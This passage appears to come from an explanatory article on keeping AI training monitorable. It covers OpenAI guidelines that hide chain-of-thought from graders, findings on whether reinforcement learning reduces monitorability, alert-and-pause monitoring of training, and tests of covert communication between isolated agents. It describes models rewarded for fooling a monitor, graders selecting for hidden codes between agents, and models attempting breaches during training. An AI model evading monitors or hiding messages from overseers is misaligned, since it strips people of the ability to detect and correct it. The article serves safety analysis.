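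OpenAI adopted this principle in reinforcement learning guidelines published on 29 September 2026. The guidelines state that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had previously disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of its recent models' training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Some exposure to graders may therefore do little harm, but the pressure in those runs was accidental, whereas the equation experiment deliberately rewarded fooling a monitor.

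There is also evidence that task rewards do not generally reduce monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of its most advanced models did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues used much smaller models and tasks in which cheating was easy and almost always rewarded, which may account for the difference.

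As reported, the guideline concerns a model's reasoning but doesn't mention messages between agents. A grader might treat such messages as ordinary output and score them. If it penalised suspicious ones, it would select for codes it could not recognise, even if it never saw either agent's private reasoning.

OpenAI's monitoring of training works mainly by alerting people. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In September, the system flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A pause doesn't teach the model which behaviour escaped notice. But if developers repeatedly adjusted the training until the alerts stopped,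 they could themselves select for undetected behaviour, though more slowly.

They would need other evidence to tell whether the behaviour had stopped or the monitor had stopped detecting it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes two relevant checks. The company measures monitorability during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from.
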